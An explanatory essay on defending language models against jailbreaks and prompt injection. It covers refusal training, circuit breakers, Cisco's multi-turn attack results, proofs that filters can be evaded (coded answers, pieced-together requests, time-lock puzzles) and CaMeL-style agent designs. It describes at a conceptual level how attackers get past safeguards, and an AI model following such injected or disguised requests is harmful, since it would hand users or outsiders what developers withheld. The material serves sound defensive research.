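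An attacker allowed to change every feature by 0.04 can move the sum by 400, from +200 to −200, but hardly affects the strong feature. An attacker allowed a total change of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by at most 2. A model that relies on the strong feature resists only the first attacker, and one that relies on the sum resists only the second. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in this problem no model's average accuracy against the two attackers can beat guessing. They do not claim that real pictures work the same way.

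On CIFAR-10, the conflict was milder. A model trained on both kinds of change got 61.1% right when the attacker could choose either kind. The best possible result, estimated from separate models trained on one kind each, was 66.2%, so covering both kinds lowered accuracy by about five points. Training also took more computation with each kind added, and it protected only partly against combinations. A model trained on small pixel changes and on rotations got 65.7% right when the attacker used one or the other, and 56.0% when the attacker mixed them.

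### Training language models against jailbreaks

Nobody can write down *S* for a language model, because the changes that matter are different ways of asking for the same harmful thing, and no program can list them. Each training method for language models replaces *S* with something developers can work with.

#### Refusal training with adversarial prompts

The most direct substitute is a collection of known jailbreaks. Developers gather successful attacks, or have a program generate them, and train the model to refuse each one. They then attack the new model and repeat the process. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model this way against one automated attack. The model resisted that attack much better than other models did, but improved far less against attacks that used fluent, ordinary-looking prompts, which it had not been trained on. Anthropic's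 early training against role-play had the same narrow effect on Claude v1.3.

In their 2026 survey, Xu, Hu and colleagues call retraining the model one of the most common defences. Retraining adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but developers have to repeat it for every new model.

#### Latent adversarial training

In latent adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to a model's internal activity that most encourages a harmful answer, and the developers train the model to refuse despite it. This makes the problem similar to the one for images, because a program can search all changes to the internal activity below a chosen size.

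The method should work well if many differently worded jailbreaks push the model into similar internal states, since training against one internal change would then protect against many prompts. Kirch and colleagues' detectors mostly failed to recognise jailbreak methods missing from their training data, which gives some reason to doubt that they do. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that their version resisted jailbreaks better than the *HarmBench* method while using orders of magnitude less computing.

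#### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their method, representation rerouting, concentrates on the harmful answer and ignores how the attacker obtained it. The developers collect harmful text and harmless text, run both through a frozen copy of the original model, and train the new model to lower this score:

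```
score = a × max(0, similarity of new and old activity on harmful text)
        + b × distance between new and old activity on harmless text
```

Similarity depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. If the old activity is (3, 4) and the new activity is (−4, 3), they are at right angles and the similarity is zero. The first term therefore pushes the model's activity on harmful material away from the states that used to produce it, and the second keeps everything else as it was. A jailbroken model that starts to write something harmful tends to break down into nonsense instead of finishing. It still has the dangerous knowledge, unlike a model whose developers removed that knowledge from the training data.

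The design looked like a way to eliminate a whole class of jailbreaks because it did not depend on any list of attacks. In the developers' own tests on two small open models, it cut harmful answers by about 90% across a range of attacks not used in training, with little loss of ability.

Peng and colleagues noted that the public broke this method within hours of its release. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people holding longer conversations succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences including circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same defences. According to Talluri, a later automated attack raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

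A defence tested only against attacks that existed before it was built usually looks stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, found that attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Earlier re-tests of image classifiers had similar results.

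#### Reasoning about the rules before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI has used this for safety. A model receives a request together with OpenAI's written safety rules and consults them as it reasons about its answer. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results and keeps the good ones. The developers then delete the rules from the requests and train the model on these examples, so that it learns both the rules and the habit of consulting them. Further training rewards answers that follow the rules.

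A model given a principle in words doesn't have to infer it from examples. Safety training leaves gaps where a model understands a form of request that it never learned to refuse, and an explicit principle might cover some of them. In tests of its own models, OpenAI reported that they resisted jailbreaks better, refused fewer harmless requests and coped better with kinds of request that their safety training had not included.

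But the same network still reads the attacker's text and does the reasoning, so an attacker can try to influence the reasoning. The rules also cannot supply facts missing from the conversation.

### Do models that refuse one message hold up in a conversation?

Conversations can directly test whether resistance to single harmful messages carries over to another form of attack. In May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI for *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco. Each model received 2,006 single harmful messages. The researchers also made 6,986 attempts in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could rephrase after a refusal or build up to a request gradually. They tested the models without the filters that companies often add, so the results mostly reflect training.

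| Model | Attacks that succeeded, single message | Attacks that succeeded, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Resistance to single-message jailbreaks carried over only partly to conversations. The five Claude models in the test each let through less than 4% of single-message attempts, but between 11% and 16% of attempts in conversations. They were still among the most resistant models, though their single-message scores overstated their resistance. Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations than on single messages. Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of single-message attempts but had the lowest failure rate of any model in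 conversations.

This reversal is odd if conversations are just a harder version of the same test, but differences between the two sets of requests may explain it. Cisco's single-message results feature hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while its conversation categories include murder, forest exploitation and extracting a model's hidden instructions. A model's score could therefore change because of the subject rather than the form of the attack. Cisco also deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed, so the percentages don't indicate how often real users succeed.

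The conversation figures also count attempts, about five per conversation, and attempts within one conversation are not independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of conversations with at least one success could range from about 11%, if the successes were clustered, to more than 50%, if they were spread out. With only about 97 conversations per model, small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be chance.

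Cisco sells products for protecting AI systems, so it benefits if customers believe that models are not secure on their own. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's emphasis, such as its title's claim that models "collapse". It is less of a reason to doubt the reported differences between models, because Cisco sells none of them.

Success rates varied far more between companies' models than between attack strategies. Cisco sorted the conversations into five strategies, whose average success rates across the 15 models ranged from 20% for the least effective to 30% for role-play, the most effective. Within each strategy, the weakest and strongest models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points. Developers can evidently train models to resist all five strategies much better than some companies do.

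Cisco tested the same Grok model with its reasoning mode on and off under the same conditions. With reasoning on, 43% of the attempts in conversations worked, about half the rate with it off. This fits the idea that a model resists better if it thinks before it answers, but Cisco did not examine whether the reasoning dealt with safety rules. GPT-5.4 comes from the company that developed training on written safety rules, yet its failure rate was nine times higher in conversations than on single messages. Companies rarely disclose exactly how they trained a commercial model, so outsiders cannot attribute these scores to any one method.

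### Does training need to be perfect?

Defenders of safety training reply that it is only one layer. A company can also add classifiers, review accounts and fix the jailbreaks that get through, so a model that refuses most attacks may be good enough. Amy Chang, who co-wrote Cisco's report, partly agrees. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, she says that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" and that the underlying model sets the floor for the whole system.

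How much a second layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. Suppose 10% of attacks get past a model's training and 5% get past a classifier. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the training, 5% get past both, and the training adds no protection beyond the classifier's. As long as either layer can block an answer by itself, adding one never lets more attacks through, but it may block more harmless requests.

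Tramèr and Boneh warn that two image classifiers that each resist one kind of change may resist neither when combined. But they also describe a combination that works, which uses the black areas that rotation leaves at the edges of a CIFAR-10 picture. A simple program can detect these areas and send rotated pictures to a model trained on rotations, while the rest go to a model trained on small pixel changes. On their figures, this pair would average about 77% accuracy across the two kinds of attack, compared with 73% for the best single model trained on both. The improvement depends on the exact sign that rotation leaves behind, and would probably shrink if an attacker learned to hide it.

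Their results also suggest that failures cluster on certain inputs. The model trained on two kinds of pixel change withstood each kind on an average of 64.1% of pictures. If its failures on the two had been independent, it would have withstood both on at most 41% of pictures, but it did so on 61.1%. Some pictures were hard whichever way the attacker altered them. Some requests may be hard in the same way because the text does not show who is asking, so a model and a classifier are likely to get the same cases wrong.

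For language models, the direct test would be to replay the same attacks against each layer alone and then against both together. Anthropic's replay of real attacks came close, but it added the classifiers one after another to a model with refusal training, so it did not measure what each would have caught alone. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and separate classifier made different mistakes, which is evidence of some independence between the two detectors but little evidence about training. A probe may also share the blind spots of the model whose activity it reads.

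Even if a test showed that a model's training and a classifier fail independently, the result would hold only for the attacks tested. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past the training can reword it until the classifier misses it too.

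## Do proofs rule out a complete fix?

A mathematical proof about a defence can cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas tests cover only the attacks somebody tried. Since 2023 several groups have published proofs that certain jailbreak defences must fail. Each proof makes assumptions about the model, the filter or the attacker, and real systems meet some of these assumptions better than others.

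### Training that makes bad behaviour rare

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) studies what training can achieve without any filter. It treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved source of text. The badly behaved source has a small weight, α, before anyone types a prompt.

A prompt changes the weights, because a model tends to continue in the manner of the text it has just read. If the bad source would be much more likely than the good one to write a given sentence, reading that sentence shifts the model towards the bad source. Wolf and colleagues assumed that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, and expressed the difference as a number, β. On average, each sentence drawn from the bad source multiplies the odds in its favour by at least e^β. If α is one in a billion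 and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148:

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad source |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001% |
| 1 | 0.000015% |
| 2 | 0.0022% |
| 3 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 98.6% |

They proved that some prompt of the following length, in sentences, makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad source:

```
length = ( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ) / β
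```

The margin ε sets how close "almost" is. Because α appears inside a logarithm, training that makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only ln(1000)/5, or about 1.4 sentences.

The theorem does not apply to a model if α is exactly zero. For a model trained on a huge collection of text and then taught to refuse, α is probably not zero, but nobody knows how to check. The assumption of two separate sources is harder to test. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a bad source from a real model, so they substituted a copy of Llama 2, a small open model, that they had trained to behave badly. They estimated that about three sentences from the copy would be enough to make the original behave badly too, and its behaviour did change within a few sentences. The behaviours they tested were being disagreeable and opposing immigration. Getting a model to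 express an unpleasant opinion is very different from getting it to give correct, detailed help with a weapon, and the theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes.

The formula suggests that a developer could protect a model by limiting prompt length. By the researchers' estimates for Llama models, the limit would have to be between one and six sentences, which would make the model nearly useless.

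Another common technique, best-of-N, generates several answers and keeps the one that a scoring model likes best. Under the same assumptions, choosing from 1,000 answers again means the attacker's prompt has to be only about 1.4 sentences longer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-N comes close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying near the original model's behaviour. A method can therefore be nearly optimal on average and still fail against a slightly longer prompt. However, Wolf and colleagues' proof requires the system to give one of the N answers, so it doesn't cover a classifier that can block all of them.

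### Filters that judge the text

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof that a filter that reads only a model's answers must allow every answer or none, if the model can write them in any code the user chooses. Suppose a model can give only four answers, and the developer forbids the fourth. The user may have agreed a code with the model in which the first answer stands for the fourth, so the filter has to forbid the first answer too. The same applies to the second and third.

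Few current systems match these assumptions, which require that the model apply any code without mistakes and that the filter not see the instructions that set up the code. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, also check what the user writes. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof does not strictly apply to a filter that sees both the user's input and the model's output, and they did not consider detectors that read a model's internal activity.

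Their second argument applies much more widely. A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something the developer wanted to forbid. For example, a company might let its assistant give total salary costs for any group of staff but never an individual's salary:

```
total for all ten staff:             412,000
total for the nine without Ana:      371,000
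Ana's salary:                         41,000
```

Both answers are within the rules, so a filter that judged each one perfectly would allow both. Any chatbot has this weakness if people can start a new conversation and its filter looks at one conversation at a time.

The user has to know how the pieces fit together, though. Glukhov and colleagues point out that supplying letters of the alphabet reveals nothing, since anyone who can arrange them into the forbidden text already knows it. The argument therefore matters more for defending against experts than against novices, who may not know which pieces to ask for. A company that reviews whole accounts may notice one person collecting the pieces, but not if that person gets some of them from another company's model.

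### Filters weaker than the model

Companies prefer filters that use much less computation than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can make a filter fail. Their proof uses cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

One kind of puzzle relies on repeated squaring. Start with 2, square it, divide by 77 and keep the remainder, then repeat. The results are:

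```
4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16
```

Most people would have to do all ten steps to find the last number. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut, because the remainders of powers of 2 divided by 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 powers. Ten squarings give 2^1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, cryptographers believe that nobody can skip the steps without knowing them, and that running more computers in parallel does not help. The puzzle's maker, who knows the primes, can therefore quickly lock a message that takes everyone else a long time to open.

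If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, Ball and colleagues proved, an attacker can disguise a harmful request so that a filter much faster than the model cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The attacker locks the request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The locked puzzle looks like random numbers, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices that go into writing an ordinary, harmless-looking prompt.

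Real systems often meet the assumption about the filter. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models it might protect. The assumption about the model is much less realistic. Ball and colleagues constructed a model that searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and obeys the message it contains, and acknowledged in 2025 that this behaviour might be contrived. The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), argues that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so one model that defeats all such filters is enough for the proof.

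That reply is effective against a regulator or vendor who hopes to put one filter in front of any model. But a developer needs a filter only for its own model, and the theorem does not rule out such a filter. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), therefore overstates what the researchers proved.

Ball and colleagues also argue that apparently contrived flaws have caused real damage. In 2016 thieves took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network by exploiting a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Modern models also follow complicated instructions, so an attacker might be able to ask for some of the behaviour the proof builds in. Quanta Magazine reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, inspired by this theory, got forbidden answers past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok in 2025, although Fairoze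 said they "didn’t really use any actual cryptography".

The researchers' own experiments are weaker support for the theorem, because the two open filters they tested were simply poor at recognising jailbreaks. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 2 missed 34% and ShieldGemma missed 79%. Llama Guard 2's failures can't be due to the imbalance that the theorem describes, because it has 8 billion parameters, more than two of the three models it was protecting.

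The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Anthropic's linear probe reads those internals, so it might detect a harmful request after the model has decoded it. The proof does not rule this out. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals.

A separate theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters on the model's answers, even those with more computing power than the model. It applies when no quick procedure can recognise the harm. Their example is a long business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of client. Instructions for making a weapon are different, because they are useful only if a reader can understand them, and a filter usually can too. Ball and colleagues agree that a filter on answers is easy to build when the harm is easy to judge.

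Developers could avoid the first theorem by making the filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the filter would then need safeguards of its own, and that a developer with a trustworthy model of that strength might as well use it to answer the questions. The first objection may be less serious, since a filter that only labels text does a narrower job than a general assistant. But every answer would need roughly twice the computing.

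### A defence with a proof

Proofs can favour the defender as well. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered attackers who add text to a harmful request in order to confuse a filter. Their procedure, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the prompt and runs the filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. Suppose a school's filter recognises "share the exam answers", but three extra words confuse it:

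```
share the exam answers blue seven lamp     not flagged
share the exam answers blue seven          not flagged
share the exam answers blue                not flagged
share the exam answers                     flagged, so block the prompt
```

The last version is the original request, so the added words cannot affect the filter's verdict on it. If the filter flags the original request and the procedure deletes up to *d* tokens from the end, adding *d* or fewer tokens there cannot get the request past the filter. This holds for every possible addition, including ones nobody has tried.

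The researchers could therefore measure the guarantee by running the filter on plain harmful requests, with no attacks. Llama 2, used as the filter, recognised 92% of 520 such requests. A much smaller classifier, trained for the job, recognised all 120 in its test set. The same percentages are guaranteed when an attacker adds text within the limit.

The cost depends on where the attacker can put the extra text. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the number of versions to check is:

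```
all at the end:        1 + d
one block anywhere:    1 + n×d − d×(d − 1)/2
scattered anywhere:    1 + C(n,1) + C(n,2) + ... + C(n,d)
```

Here *C(n,j)* is the number of ways to choose *j* tokens out of *n*. Some examples:

| Tokens in the prompt | Most tokens the attacker adds | All at the end | One block anywhere | Scattered anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 40 | 211 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 | 106 | 60,460 |
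| 100 | 6 | 7 | 586 | about 1.27 billion |

On harmless prompts averaging about 14 tokens, the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt to protect against six scattered tokens, while a single check took a hundredth of a second. Real prompts can be thousands of tokens long.

Every extra check is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of shortened texts, and its mistakes were independent, it would block 0.7% of harmless prompts after 7 checks and 44% after 586. Kumar and colleagues did much better by including shortened harmless prompts in the classifier's training. Their procedure still accepted 98% of harmless prompts when it deleted blocks of up to 30 tokens from anywhere in the prompt.

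But better training cannot remove all these mistakes. If someone types "explain how not to cheat in exams", one of the shortened versions is "explain how to cheat in exams". Even a perfect filter would flag that version, so the procedure blocks a harmless question.

The certificate holds only if the longer prompt contains the original request word for word. It doesn't cover an attacker who rewords or translates the request, or who spreads it over a conversation. It also gives no protection for requests that the filter misses in their plain form, which was 8% of them with Llama 2. Within those limits, erase-and-check meets the test for class elimination. The forbidden behaviour is defined exactly, as adding up to *d* tokens to a request that the filter recognises. Ordinary code does the deleting, and the rule covers every future addition. But the class is small, and an attacker can get outside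 it by changing a few words of the request.

Later certificates have similar conditions. A defence called SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly alters characters in each. Its guarantee assumes that the jailbreak fails once at least a certain number of characters in the attacker's added text have changed. This is plausible for strings of nonsense, but an argument in ordinary English usually survives a few typing errors. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests such conditions against attacks that depend on meaning. It finds that one defence, which hides random parts of a prompt and has a model fill in the gaps, does not reliably remove what the attacker meant. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a newer, similar method, which its developers say also resists attacks adapted to it. Buyers should ask which attacks a guarantee covers.

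### Rice's theorem and the Rust compiler

Glukhov and colleagues' remaining argument against filters uses a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, as long as the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever prints "hello". Take any program P, and write a second program that runs P silently and then prints "hello". The second program prints "hello" exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every P, so no such checker can exist.

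A prompt can contain a program, or instructions that amount to one, and a filter may need to know what the model would produce by following them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can judge all such prompts correctly. They acknowledge that the theorem they rely on does not strictly apply, because it concerns computers with unlimited memory, while real prompts and computers are finite, but they point out that people who write malware detectors have the same difficulty in practice.

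Rice's theorem also covers memory errors, and yet Rust prevents them outside unsafe code. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. A compiler can still be useful if it makes mistakes in only one direction, by rejecting every program that it cannot show to be safe. It will then reject some safe programs too. The Rust compiler rejects this one:

```
let message = String::from("hello");
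if late  { drop(message); }
if !late { println!("{}", message); }
```

The program is harmless. It either releases the message or prints it, and it can never do both, because `late` does not change between the two lines. The compiler does not follow that reasoning. It only works out that the message might already be gone by the last line, and refuses. The programmer can write the same thing another way:

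```
let message = String::from("hello");
if late { drop(message); } else { println!("{}", message); }
```

This version compiles. The programmer has lost perhaps a minute, and no user of the finished program will ever know.

The equivalent trade for a language model would be to refuse every request it cannot show to be harmless. Glukhov and colleagues describe the strictest form, in which the developer approves every permitted input and output in advance. They concede that this would reduce the model to little more than a large lookup table. Approving only the outputs would not be enough, because users who could freely tell the model when to give each of two approved answers could extract forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 8,000 requests.

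A stricter classifier does not provide the same guarantee as a compiler. It still lets through any request that doesn't look harmful, so an attacker can succeed by making a harmful request look innocent. A developer could reverse the default and answer only requests that look clearly harmless, but this would refuse far more people and still rely on a trained model's judgement.

### Who pays for the refusals?

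A compiler that rejects a safe program inconveniences a programmer once, before release, but a safeguard that refuses a harmless request inconveniences the user and then the next user who makes a similar request. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newest published classifiers, a service with ten million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them, most presumably from honest users.

Almost any safe program that Rust rejects has an equivalent that it accepts, so the programmer also has a way round the refusal. A toxicologist who asks about a nerve agent may have no other way to put her question, because the classifier blocks the subject itself. An attacker could also use any wording that the classifier accepted from her. For the same reason, the developer cannot safely explain in detail why the classifier refused her question. A compiler can give detailed error messages because the programmers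 who read them are not the attackers it protects the program against.

Developers can keep the cost down by refusing strictly only on subjects, such as nerve agents, that few honest people need help with.

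## Which defences do not depend on recognising an attack?

A safeguard that classifies requests by their text will sometimes refuse an honest user. A parameterised query avoids this by never classifying the input. AI developers can aim for something similar by stopping outside text from steering an AI agent, leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, or keeping the most capable model away from most users.

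### The NCSC's argument about prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it send emails, move files or make payments. These tools make prompt injection more dangerous, because hostile text in an email or web page may get the agent to use them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a stranger who emails someone's AI assistant and tells it to forward all of that person's mail.

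David C argued in December 2025 that developers should stop thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan that text for attacks. In his view, these measures can reduce successful attacks but not end them, because they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He is especially wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

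He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the whole system can do, whatever the model has read. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

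One such defence reduces a model's rights to those of the person whose text it reads. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The idea came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person who proposed one solution, apparently this one, acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

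David C's argument concerns current models, and a future design might do better. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper, treats separating instructions from data inside a model as an open research problem, "if attainable". It asks how to define this separation precisely and whether anyone could build a practical model that provably meets the definition. For now, separation inside the model fails the first question of the test for class elimination.

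### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL puts a security boundary around the model, which remains as easy to confuse as before. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, described it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their co-author Christoph Kern led Google's work against cross-site scripting. The design refines an idea from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can call tools but never reads outside text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

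Suppose a user asks her assistant to send the budget to the address in Julia's last email. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program. As TechSpot explains, CaMeL uses a stripped-down version of Python for this. In simplified form:

```
email   = get_last_email(sender="Julia")
address = quarantined_model("find the email address", email)
budget  = get_file("budget.pdf")
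send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then carries out the program one line at a time:

1. It fetches the email and labels the text as coming from outside. The privileged model never sees the text.
2. It passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The address came from the email, so the interpreter gives it the same label.
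3. It fetches the budget and labels it with the names of the people who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, it checks the labels against a rule that the developer wrote, for example that a file may go only to people who may read it. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no way to forward anything, and the program already exists and contains no forwarding step.

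The quarantined model might still return the attacker's address instead of the one the user wanted. The fixed plan cannot prevent this, because the user asked for the budget to be sent to an address from the email. The labels can stop the budget from being sent, because the attacker is not allowed to read it.

The rule that outside text cannot add a step to the program passes the test for class elimination. It is exact, the interpreter enforces it without judging the text, and it covers every future email. The rule about labels also passes if developers label data and set permissions correctly. Neither rule protects the content of a permitted message. If the user asks for a summary of Julia's email, whoever wrote the email can influence the summary. Parameterised queries have a similar limit, since a visitor can still replace one legal value with another.

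### What the protection costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hostile text can divert an agent from its work. They ran each task three times. With no attack present and its permission checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of the 48 runs (37.5%), about half its score with the checks off.

They also tested nine attacks on each task, making 144 combinations. In 97 of these, the attack needed a tool that a program for the user's task would never call, so fixing the plan in advance should be enough to stop it. The other 47 also need the permission checks. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but some runs did not finish. With the checks off, some attacks succeeded, including two of the 97. In both, the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely,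 and the privileged model wrote a program that did whatever the file said.

Another group saw a similar drop in usefulness on AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat program Slack. Their system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 tasks without its security policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. They observed that many of the tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would permit. A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants outside text to determine who gets the money.

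Garby and colleagues built an agent that deals with such cases by letting the plan explicitly approve a piece of outside data. The approval is visible in the program, so someone can check it. Their agent completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. When the researchers removed the option to approve data, the agent blocked the attack but completed notably fewer legitimate tasks.

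The CaMeL paper reports the same kind of failure and excludes it from the attacks that CaMeL claims to stop. Tracking where data came from cannot separate a genuine payment instruction from a forged one in the same file. Someone has to judge the content, which is the problem these systems were designed to avoid.

Garby and colleagues also found two gaps through which secret data could leak past CaMeL's labels. First, the interpreter labels what a program does but can miss actions that a secret causes the program to skip. Second, no labels applied in the ordinary code around the interpreter. Developers can fix these implementation flaws, but the flaws show that the guarantee holds only where CaMeL tracks the data.

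The researchers proved that their own system has a property called noninterference, and they checked the proof by computer. If two runs differ only in their secret data, someone who may not see secrets has the same chance of observing any given result in both. The one exception is that a secret may affect whether the program finishes. The proof also assumes that labels are correct, and a plan that approves hostile data weakens the protection. The researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in CaMeL because they were comparing it with their own rival system, but CaMeL's developers had also called for a formal proof.

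*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists Task Shield, a defence that checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal. Task Shield let 2.07% of AgentDojo attacks succeed, while the agent completed 69.79% of its tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with CaMeL's because the tests used different tasks and models. An attacker who can keep trying might still get past Task Shield, but more attempts do not help against a program that lacks the step the attack needs.

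*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Planning everything in advance worked better than one might expect, but vague tasks were harder because the planner had to prepare for many possible situations. *SPA* (2026) extended the approach to agents that keep information between requests, where hostile text saved during one request could cause harm in a later one. It keeps the labels attached to stored data and requires a complete plan before any tool runs.

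### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Many products don't need an agent that can attempt any task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build more limited agents. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

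| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of an email the plan sends |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
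| Dual model | The planning model handles outside text only by a label, without reading it | Change what the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the content of permitted messages |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence which action the model chose earlier |

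For example, a company might ask an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent could read a hostile file and send other documents to an attacker. In the map-reduce design, one model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file would be wrongly classified as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved by writing a fake one.

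Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They also warn that asking users to confirm every action is a weak substitute, because tired users approve actions without reading them. A company therefore has to decide which tasks its agent needs to do before choosing a design.

### Why these designs do not stop ordinary jailbreaks

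CaMeL protects the user from other people's text. It treats the user's own request as trusted, and its privileged model turns that request into a program. If the user asks for instructions for making a nerve agent, the program might be a single line that calls a model to write them and shows her the result. The interpreter would not stop this program, because no outsider has changed the plan and no private data has gone to the wrong person.

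The user of an email assistant also gains nothing by attacking it, because it has the same access to her mail as she does. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot wants something that the developer is trying to withhold. The harm is in the answer itself, and nobody can yet define exactly which answers are harmful.

Some of the narrower designs do resist jailbreaks. A shop's chatbot that can only show one of ten prepared replies will never explain how to make a weapon, whatever the customer types. Context minimisation gives similar but looser protection. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's words, and has the model write a reply from the search results alone. Both designs work because the developer knows in advance what an acceptable reply contains,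 but a general assistant has to answer questions its developer never thought of.

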